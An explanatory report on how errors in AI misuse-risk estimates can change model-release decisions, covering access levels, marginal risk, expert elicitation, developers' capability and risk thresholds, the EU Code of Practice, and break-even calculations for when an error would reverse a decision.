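# How Errors in Risk Estimates Change AI Deployment Decisions

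## Deployment decisions and the risk estimates behind them

A deployment decision is a choice to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model, release it with limits, or withhold it. Developers make most of these decisions, though governments sometimes make or overrule them. The case for release is usually easy to see, because people want to use the model. The harms are harder to judge, because the most serious ones, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen with a model's help, have rarely or never happened. The decision therefore rests partly on an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, which may be wrong by a factor of two, ten or more. Some decisions would stay the same even if the estimate were ten times higher, while others would change if it rose by a third.

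### From withholding a model to publishing its weights

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Who holds the weights affects what the developer can still do after release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed through staged, hosted and cloud access to downloadable and fully open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale. The table simplifies the scale and adds the developer's remaining options.

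| Access level | What users can do | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing | Release the model later, at any level |
| Vetted partners only | Test or use the model on agreed terms | Watch each partner's use and end it |
| Public service with safeguards | Send requests through an app or from their own software | Monitor use, block accounts, tighten safeguards, withdraw the model |
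| Public service with fine-tuning | Also train the hosted model further for their own purposes | The same, although users' training can weaken the safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and alter the model on their own machines | Publish a newer version, which nobody has to adopt |

A company that hosts its own model can cut off an abusive user and repair a fault for everyone at once, but it can't do either for weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated user will find a copy elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

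The division is less clear than it looks in the table. Thieves can steal a closed model's weights, which amounts to an involuntary release, and withdrawing a service does not undo attacks already carried out with it. Withholding a model also causes a permanent loss, because the people who would have used it do not get those months back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in an economic model. For open-weight release, the model includes a one-time loss from giving up the ability to recall the weights, on top of the losses from ordinary misuse. It also allows for one-time losses under controlled access, for instance when an intruder compromises the provider.

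Still, a mistaken estimate is more serious at the bottom of the table than in the middle. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the provider may notice this in its own records and can tighten access. A developer that has published the weights has no such records and cannot take the weights back. Tse and colleagues point out that the estimates are also least certain for open weights, because attackers can often remove a model's safety training with a small amount of further training, and reviewers have trouble judging beforehand how well the safety training will hold.

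One response is to release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, Z.AI then broadened access, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Each stage gave Z.AI a chance to correct its risk estimate before releasing the weights, which cannot be undone.

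### What the estimate has to measure

A risk estimate has two parts, the probability of a harmful event and the size of the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage gives an expected harm of $100 million a year.

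For misuse, it often helps to split the probability further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three quantities: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. With 200 attempted attacks a year, a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. Errors also multiply, so if each input is twice its true value, the result is eight times its true value.

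Developers' published assessments often go little further than reporting a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Such a score is not itself a risk estimate, and Touzet and colleagues treat it as an input to one. A high score on virology questions, for example, doesn't measure how many people want to make a pathogen, what equipment they would need, or where else they would fail.

A correct risk estimate can still mislead a developer if it measures total risk. The deployment decision depends on marginal risk, which is the harm expected with a deployment minus the harm expected without it. Suppose that the yearly chance of an attack costing $50 billion is 2.0% if a developer withholds a model and 2.1% if the developer releases it. The total expected harm after release is $1.05 billion a year, but withholding the model would prevent only $50 million of that. A developer that weighed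 the full $1.05 billion against the benefits of release would overstate the harm from releasing the model, because $1 billion of it is expected either way.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models and concludes that existing research is too thin to establish that risk. Marginal risk is hard to estimate partly because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. When the two are close, a small error in either can be as large as the difference. In the example, if the true chance after release were 2.2% rather than 2.1%, the estimate of total risk would be off by about 5%, but the estimate of marginal risk would be off by a factor of two.

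Developers can partly assess a new model's risk by comparing it with what people already have. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the hands-on knowledge that biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading Chinese open-weight models of the time performed comparably. This suggests that the release added little risk, since anyone could already download a model about as good. But the test measured capability, and developers still need to estimate how that capability would translate into attacks and casualties.

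The marginal risk of releasing a model also depends on who could obtain a substitute without the release. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute for a withheld model, through theft, copying or a rival's release, while ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the attackers would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and the defenders 50%. If both groups found the model equally useful, releasing it then would add less to the attackers' capability than to the defenders'. Low-skilled opportunists have hardly any other way to get a substitute, so they would gain nearly the model's full capability. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but they show why a single figure for marginal risk can obscure large differences between groups.

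A well-known objection to reasoning at the margin, which Bengio and colleagues also raise, is that small increases add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer measures its own model. Ten releases that each add a tenth of a percentage point would raise the yearly chance in the example from 2% to 3%, though each would have looked minor. This is a reason to track the total as well as the margin, but it does not change what a single decision can prevent.

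### Why experts supply the numbers

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but most of the harms considered here have few past cases to count. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) explain that these risks are hard to estimate because historical evidence is limited, the models change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour after release. Waiting for better data is also a decision, and harm may occur before those data are available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

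Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on how common they can be. The bound is loose. Thirty years without an attack would rule out only yearly probabilities above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence, and hardly any of those years would include capable AI models. For cyberattacks, there is much more data on past attacks, but it does not show directly how many more attacks a new model would cause.

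So analysts ask experts. Elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from them, designed to limit familiar errors such as giving too much weight to a recent and vivid incident. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the others, and seeing each other's reasons lets them discover that they had understood the question differently.

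In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a large study of this kind, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. In the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of the panel's answers and the written reasons for them, and could revise their own answers.

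Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts also talk to each other between two rounds of private estimates but need not agree. For every quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a confidence between 50% and 100% that the range contains the true value. Asking for the extremes first is meant to counter overconfidence. The work involved keeps panels small. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), and each had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single ransomware scenario.

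The experts' answers then need a summary, such as the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the average, which a few very high answers can raise considerably. A survey of 1,321 AI researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. If a decision depended on whether this probability exceeded 10%, the median and the mean would support different choices. Murray and colleagues take medians between the two rounds so that outliers do not dominate the discussion. But a decision-maker who cares about expected harm and trusts every expert equally has reason to use the mean, because the few who give high probabilities may be right.

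A 90% interval is a range that a forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It is easy to confuse with the spread of answers across a panel. The middle 90% of the researchers in that survey gave answers from 0% to 70%, a range that measures how much they disagreed, not how sure each one was. A narrow spread does not imply accuracy either. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, probably because the models were trained on much the same texts.

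### When an error changes the decision

Suppose a developer will publish a model's weights only if doing so adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a certain attack. (Developers' actual rules are more complicated.) For a first model, experts estimate that publishing would add 0.02 points, when it would really add 0.2. They are wrong by a factor of ten, but publishing is still the right decision under the rule. For a second model, they estimate 0.8 points and the true figure is 1.2. This estimate is wrong by a factor of only 1.5, yet it leads the developer to publish weights that it should have withheld. The direction of the error also matters. If the true figure for the second model had been 0.08, the experts would again have been wrong by a factor of ten, but publishing would have been the right decision.

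The accuracy of a risk estimate is separate from the robustness of the decision based on it. To judge whether an error in the estimate would change the decision, one needs to know both how large the error is likely to be and how far the estimate is from the limit.

Saeri and colleagues report real figures of this sort, although their 10% mark is only a reference point for comparing risks, not a release rule that anyone uses. The panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, if organisations carry on as usual, was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races between developers. If the true probability were below 10%, the first estimate would be more than twice the true value, and the second more than about 1.7 times. The researchers warn that small changes in how they defined the severity levels could have moved some risks near the 10% mark across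 it. They also give a 95% confidence interval for each mean, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. These intervals show how precisely they measured the panel's average belief, and the true probability could lie well outside them.

People can also reach opposite decisions without anyone making an error. Two governments may agree that a release would add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, yet one may permit it because its limit is one point while the other forbids it because its limit is a tenth of a point. Murray and colleagues use the term risk tolerance for the level of risk that an organisation, regulator or society considers acceptable. The US aviation regulator sets an explicit one, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI has no settled equivalent, and Touzet and colleagues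 leave the choice to policymakers because they see it as a matter of preference. Better evidence can correct the estimate of half a point but cannot determine where either government should set its limit.

In practice, estimates of risk are easily mixed with judgements about how much risk is acceptable. An expert who favours caution may give a higher probability without saying so, and a reader will then mistake a view about acceptable risk for a finding about the world. The measure of harm can also include value judgements. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel, one million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion and a lasting collapse of democracy all counted as catastrophic. The researchers concede that these may not be equivalent, so two experts who expected the same events could still have given different numbers.

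## Stating the decision as a rule that can be tested

Whether an error in an estimate changes a decision depends on how the decision-maker uses the estimate. If a developer weighs everything informally and then announces a release, nobody can tell what it would have done with a risk estimate ten times higher. With a stated rule, one can put in the higher estimate and see whether the decision changes.

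Three kinds of rule are in use or under discussion. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or amount of harm. The third kind compares the expected benefits and harms of each access level and selects the best level. All three depend on uncertain numbers, some of which are not stated in the rule itself.

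### Capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build their safety policies around capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with basic relevant training) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

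To apply the rule, OpenAI first sets the scores that suggest a model may have reached a level, then runs automated tests. An internal advisory group weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

The definition omits the numbers needed to turn a test score into a risk estimate, such as how many people would try to make a weapon and how many of them would succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it isn't clear whether a High model enables 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 50 novices a year tried, a model exactly at the threshold would lead to one success every 200 years at 0.01% and 50 a year at 100%.

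For the same reason, a model's distance from the threshold is a poor guide to its distance from unacceptable risk. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a test and a model scores 54%. The risk may be a tenth of what the developer would accept, or it may already be unacceptable if the threshold is too high. More test questions would make the score more precise but wouldn't show which is true.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models above the threshold, developers should make a "strong argument" that such people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This is close to a limit on marginal risk, but it doesn't include a number. Two readers could look at the same evidence and disagree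 about whether the argument succeeds, because one takes "significantly" to mean a doubling and the other takes it to mean a 10% increase. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

The original version of the policy was easier to test, because it fixed the consequence of crossing a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version tied each capability level to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, the "strong argument" standard has been a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for this threshold but does not guarantee it. The company's reason is that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

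Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its September 2025 update added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to the assessment process. In April 2026, it introduced tracked capability levels in some domains. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which provides a margin in case a test understates the model's ability.

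The burden of proof is also part of the rule. Even with the same threshold, a developer that acts only once it is sure will sometimes miss a dangerous model, while one that acts whenever it can't rule out the danger will sometimes restrict a harmless one. OpenAI tightened its controls on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it confirmed the rating about three weeks later in *Path to Astra*. The framework's wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it.

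### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold states the limit in terms of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form as a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This form makes the main uncertain number, the risk estimate, explicit. Most of the remaining hidden uncertainty is in how the terms are defined.

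One such definition is the range of harms that the limit covers. US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about as strict. A developer that applied 100 in a million to each danger separately would allow three times as much total risk with the same number.

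The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. For marginal risk, the developer must also say whether it is comparing its release with a world that has only older AI models, its competitors' current models, or the models it expects them to release soon. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count expected models, each could behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will.

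The choice of limit can matter far more than a tenfold error in the estimate. A survey of industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000.

Many industries use two limits instead of one. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, operators usually reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This middle band spans a factor of 100, so an estimate that is ten times too low can put a plant in the wrong band but cannot make an unacceptable risk look broadly acceptable.

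Koessler and colleagues think developers should use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The developer chooses a risk limit, models how a capability could lead to harm, and finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that 20 groups try each year and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model, or about 0.2% in total. The model may then raise each group's chance by 0.005 points, to 0.015%, so the developer sets the capability threshold at the test score that corresponds to that increase. If 60 groups actually try, a model exactly at the capability threshold adds 0.3 points, three times the limit, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the model's test score.

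Their first argument for risk thresholds is that people care about harm to society, and a capability is only a proxy for that harm. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a developer check that it protects people as well against biological attacks as against cyberattacks. A limit chosen in advance obliges the developer to act on its estimate and makes it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers remain free to find better ones.

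The main argument against fixed risk limits is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know their models while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. General-purpose models also have so many uses that someone has to decide which consequences count, and there is no agreed way to decide how much risk is acceptable. A fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each estimate one step of an attack.

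They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should "inform" decisions but not "determine" them. When an estimate exceeds the limit, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further evaluations. It would consider the estimate alongside capability thresholds and other factors. As estimates improve, the limits could have more influence on decisions.

A capability threshold only partly avoids the unreliable estimate, which makes this argument less convincing. Tests of capability are more repeatable than estimates of risk, but whoever chose the cutoff had to make some judgement about risk, even if they never wrote it down. Koessler and colleagues accept this, which is why they want risk estimates to help set the cutoff. Their advice that estimates should inform the final decision still makes sense, since a strict rule based on a poor estimate can be badly wrong. But "inform"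 needs a definite meaning before anyone can test it. If a high enough estimate triggers an outside evaluation, for example, one can calculate how large an error would change whether the evaluation happens, which is impossible if the estimate is simply one consideration among several.

### Comparing benefits and harms across access levels

A threshold determines whether an access level is permissible, while a comparison is meant to find the best one. The developer estimates each level's benefit and marginal harm, subtracts the harm from the benefit, and chooses the level with the highest result. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

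| Access level | Expected benefit | Expected marginal harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted partners only | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Public service with safeguards | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| Downloadable weights | 600 | 500 | 100 |

On these figures, the developer should offer a public service. If it had instead adopted a risk threshold of $100 million a year, it could have given the model to vetted partners only. The estimates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

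This rule needs more numbers than the others, and the benefit estimates are as uncertain as the harm estimates. Benefits have to be marginal too, so if most users would otherwise use a rival's model that is nearly as good, the gain from release is only the difference in quality. Using a single unit also implicitly puts a value on each death and on benefits that nobody pays for. A table of yearly figures leaves out the one-time loss that Commey attaches to publishing weights, unless the developer adds it.

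Expected values also leave out any extra weight a decision-maker gives to very large losses. A certain loss of $150 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $150 billion have the same expected harm, but many people would pay more to avoid the second. A decision-maker who shares this preference should include it in the rule, because otherwise they are likely to object to the result later without explaining why.

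Few regulators have set their limits by this kind of analysis. Koessler and colleagues describe an exception in shipping. Regulators there looked at aviation to work out how much benefit society seems to require for each expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of something like a basic scientific discovery.

Among the three companies' policies, Anthropic's comes closest to requiring a comparison of risks and benefits. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The policy does not require numbers or a common unit, so an outsider cannot calculate how much worse the risks would have to be to change Anthropic's conclusion.

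Anthropic and OpenAI also let other developers' actions affect their decisions. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must find that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk", announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. Under these clauses, a decision can depend on an estimate of marginal risk.

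### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. For each serious risk they identify, signatories must define how they will decide whether it is acceptable. They normally do this with measurable tiers of model capability, and they may add risk estimates.

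Signatories must apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, abilities that emerge later, and safeguards that work less well than expected. They may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

Signatories must also justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office that describes the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to requiring them to state how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. But the chapter doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or the size of the margin, so a developer could follow the procedure correctly with a high limit and a thin margin. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices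 align with the Code and with Californian law, and describes the Preparedness Framework as their foundation.

### Why the rule comes before the results

Risk managers normally set their criteria at the planning stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order: plan, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them against those criteria, and then reduce them. The order matters because several rules are usually defensible, and someone who has seen the results can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

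*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a testable rule requires. The paper examines how an organisation should approve changes to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands. Two of the changes were safety gates that block a suspicious action and let the agent try again. Before reading the results, the researchers declared that they would approve a gate only if harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and the agent succeeded in at least 37%, each with 95% confidence. They defined harm as an executed action that broke the test environment's written policy.

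Existing records of 7,200 runs were not enough to decide either case. They showed only that the harm rate was between 24.4% and 34.5% with one gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% with the other. The researchers then reran the parts that the records left unresolved and estimated the rates at 27.9% and 15.8%, respectively. Under the rule, they rejected the first gate and approved the second, and live tests led to the same decisions.

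If Zhao and colleagues had chosen the rule afterwards, a ceiling of 30% would have seemed about as reasonable as 25%, and it might have let the first gate through. They could also have counted harm slightly differently. If they had treated every blocked action as the end of the run, the first gate's harm rate would have been 24.45%, just under the 25% ceiling. The choice of margin matters too, because an estimate can fall below a limit when its upper confidence bound does not. They warn that an organisation could choose the ceiling, the counting method or the margin to favour approval, and they recommend declaring all three in advance. Their harm rates came from thousands of recorded runs. Estimates of catastrophic misuse are much less precise, which leaves far more room for this kind of choice.

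The experiment also shows that a rule must cover undecided cases. The records alone were not enough to decide between "approve" and "reject" for either gate, but the researchers could collect more data. A developer close to a release date may not have time to do that, so it should decide beforehand whether to release or hold back when the evidence is unclear.

AI changes quickly, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A developer can still use fixed rules, because it only needs to fix the rule for one decision at a time and can revise it before the next. If it finds a flaw partway through a decision, it can correct the rule and publish the result under both versions, so that readers can see whether the correction changed the decision.

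### What to write down before testing

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want decision-makers to describe the decision and how they have framed it, the system and its surroundings, and the case for thinking it safe. They should also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. To test a decision against errors in its estimates, the record has to include:

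- the access levels under consideration, including withholding the model, and the date on which the developer will look at the decision again
- what the world would be like without the release, including which rival models people could use
- the harm measure: which events count, in what unit, over what period, where, and how directly the model must have contributed
- the rule, stated so that any set of estimates leads to one access level, with a default for undecided cases and the name of whoever can override it
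- the limit, or for a comparison the rate at which benefits offset harms
- every uncertain input, with its estimate, range and source, including the assumed link from test scores to harm
- which summary of the estimates the rule uses, such as the median, the mean or an upper bound
- the safety margin, and the errors it is meant to cover
- the version of the rule and the date on which the developer adopted it, which should be earlier than the results

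## Calculating the error that would reverse a decision

A developer with a written rule can calculate the break-even factor, the multiple by which its risk estimate must be wrong for the decision to change.

Governments already use the method for other decisions. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, calls the break-even figure a "switching value" and tells officials to calculate it for at least their preferred option.

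The calculations in this section all use one invented example. A developer must choose between releasing a model to the public and restricting it to vetted partners. Public release is worth $5 billion a year more than restricted release, but it adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would cause $200 billion of damage.

### The break-even factor under each kind of rule

Under a risk threshold, the developer may release the model as long as the true risk is below the limit. The break-even factor is therefore the limit divided by the estimate:

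break-even factor = risk threshold ÷ estimated risk

Suppose the developer will accept at most one percentage point of added risk. It estimates 0.5 points, so the error factor that would reverse its decision is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and it should have restricted the model if the true figure is more than twice the estimate. If it had estimated 4 points, the rule would have required restriction, and that decision would be wrong only if the estimate was at least four times the true figure.

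If the developer compares benefits and harms instead, it should release the model as long as the benefit exceeds the expected harm:

break-even factor = benefit ÷ (probability × harm)

Here the expected harm is 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion a year, so the break-even factor is 5 ÷ 1 = 5. With the same estimates, the decision to release can withstand a fivefold error under this rule but only a twofold error under the other. The break-even factor therefore depends on both the estimate and the decision rule.

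The developer can also solve for the probability p at which the two access levels are equally good. At that probability, the expected harm, p × $200 billion, equals the benefit of $5 billion, so p is 2.5%. This is five times the estimate of 0.5% because the benefit is five times the expected harm at that estimate.

Doctors have a similar formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the example, restricting the model is the treatment, and the disease is an attack that public release would cause. If the attack would happen, restriction saves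 $200 billion and gives up $5 billion, so B is $195 billion. If it wouldn't, restriction costs $5 billion, so H is $5 billion. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 195/5) = 1/40, which is again 2.5%.

The formula assumes that the probability and the values are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors break this assumption when they define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, because they then count the event in both the probability and the value. An analyst of misuse can make a related mistake. If the 0.5% is the chance of a successful attack, the $200 billion must be the loss from a successful attack. If the $200 billion were an average over all attempts, including failures, the analyst would be discounting for failure twice, and the break-even factor would be too high.

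The same equation is useful when the benefit is harder to value than the harm. If the expected harm is $1 billion a year, public release is worthwhile if its advantage over restricted release is worth more than that. The developer may find it easier to judge whether wider scientific use is worth that much than to put a figure on it. *The Green Book* recommends this approach for benefits that officials can't express in money, and says they should use past evidence to explain whether the required value is likely.

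### When several numbers are wrong

A break-even factor of 5 is a limit on the total error, and errors in separate inputs multiply. If the probability and the damage are both twice the estimates, the expected harm is 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, and public release is still the better choice. If both are three times the estimates, the expected harm is 1.5% of $600 billion, or $9 billion, and the developer should have restricted the model. The decision changes when both estimates are too low by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 5. If the estimate were the product of four inputs, the decision would change when each was too low by a factor of only about 1.5.

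Overestimating the benefit reduces the same margin. If public release is worth only $2.5 billion a year more, the factor falls from 5 to 2.5. A choice of values can have the same effect. The factor would also be 2.5 for a developer that counted very large losses at twice their dollar value.

When there are more than two access levels, the developer has to find which one would replace its first choice. In the previous section's four-way comparison, a public service came out best, with a benefit of $400 million a year and a harm of $150 million. If the true harms are all the same multiple of the estimates, the public service becomes worse than withholding the model at a multiple of 2.67 (400 ÷ 150). But it becomes worse than access for vetted partners at 2.07 (300 ÷ 145), because it offers $300 million more benefit than vetted access and does $145 million more harm. Publishing the weights becomes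 the best choice at multiples below 0.57. The developer's decision therefore holds for any multiple between 0.57 and 2.07, a smaller margin than it would have found by comparing the public service only with withholding.

Medical researchers use intervals of this kind to test treatment recommendations. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to pooled trials of weight-loss diets. The pooled results favoured low-fat diets, with low-carbohydrate diets a close second. The researchers raised and lowered the result of each of the ten direct comparisons between types of diet, and recorded when the recommendation changed and what replaced it. In six comparisons, an error of 5 kg in either direction did not change the recommendation. In three, an error of about 1 kg, which they considered plausible,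 would make low-carbohydrate diets the best choice.

Other researchers had already graded the quality of the evidence for every comparison, but the grades had no apparent relation to which errors could change the recommendation. One comparison graded "low" would have had to be wrong by 4.5 kg to change it. This suggests that an AI developer could spend a lot of effort improving its weakest estimate without making the decision any safer.

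### How likely the error is to be large enough

A break-even factor of 5 is reassuring only if fivefold errors are rare. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses this problem in US regulation. Sunstein proposed judging break-even values against benchmarks, such as using the value that agencies place on preventing a death, then about $9 million, as a possible upper bound on the value of preventing a lesser injury. The reply finds that his proposal goes further than official US policy, which strongly recommends reporting break-even values. A developer has no benchmark this convenient for the probability of a new kind of attack, and has to judge the break-even probability by the likely error in its estimate.

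That likely error can be expressed as an error factor. If an estimate of 0.5% has an error factor of 10, its 90% interval runs from 0.05% to 5%. A decision is robust to this uncertainty if every value in the interval leads to the same decision. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* applies this test to advice on preventing accidents to young children. In the example, public release passes the test if the error factor is below 5.

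A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a bad one. Calculating the chance of reversal requires assuming a shape for the error, and risk analysts often choose the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be more than double the estimate as less than half of it. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, recommends the lognormal for failure rates because it excludes negative values and has a long upper tail. It also suits estimates that analysts obtain by multiplication, since the product of many independent uncertain numbers tends towards this shape.

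The derivation takes three steps. Write k for the error factor, b for the break-even factor and ln for the natural logarithm.

1. The true value equals the estimate times an unknown error. The logarithm of the error follows a normal curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ.
2. By the definition of the error factor, 5% of errors are larger than k. On a normal curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. So ln k = 1.645 × σ, and σ = ln k ÷ 1.645.
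3. The decision reverses if the error is larger than b, which lies ln b ÷ σ standard deviations above the centre.

This gives the formula below, in which Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations.

chance of reversal = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln b ÷ ln k)

For a break-even factor of 5 and an error factor of 10, the number in brackets is 1.645 × 1.609 ÷ 2.303, or 1.15. About 12.5% of a normal curve lies above that point.

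| Break-even factor | Error factor 2 | Error factor 3 | Error factor 5 | Error factor 10 | Error factor 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | 27% | 34% | 39% | 42% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 24% | 31% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | below 0.1% | 0.8% | 5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| 10 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.9% | 5% | 13% |
| 20 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 7% |

Whenever the two factors are equal, the chance is 5%. If the break-even factor is the square root of the error factor, as with 3 and 9, the chance is about 20%. The table also works for decisions to restrict a model if the break-even factor is inverted, so the row for 3 applies when the estimate is three times the limit.

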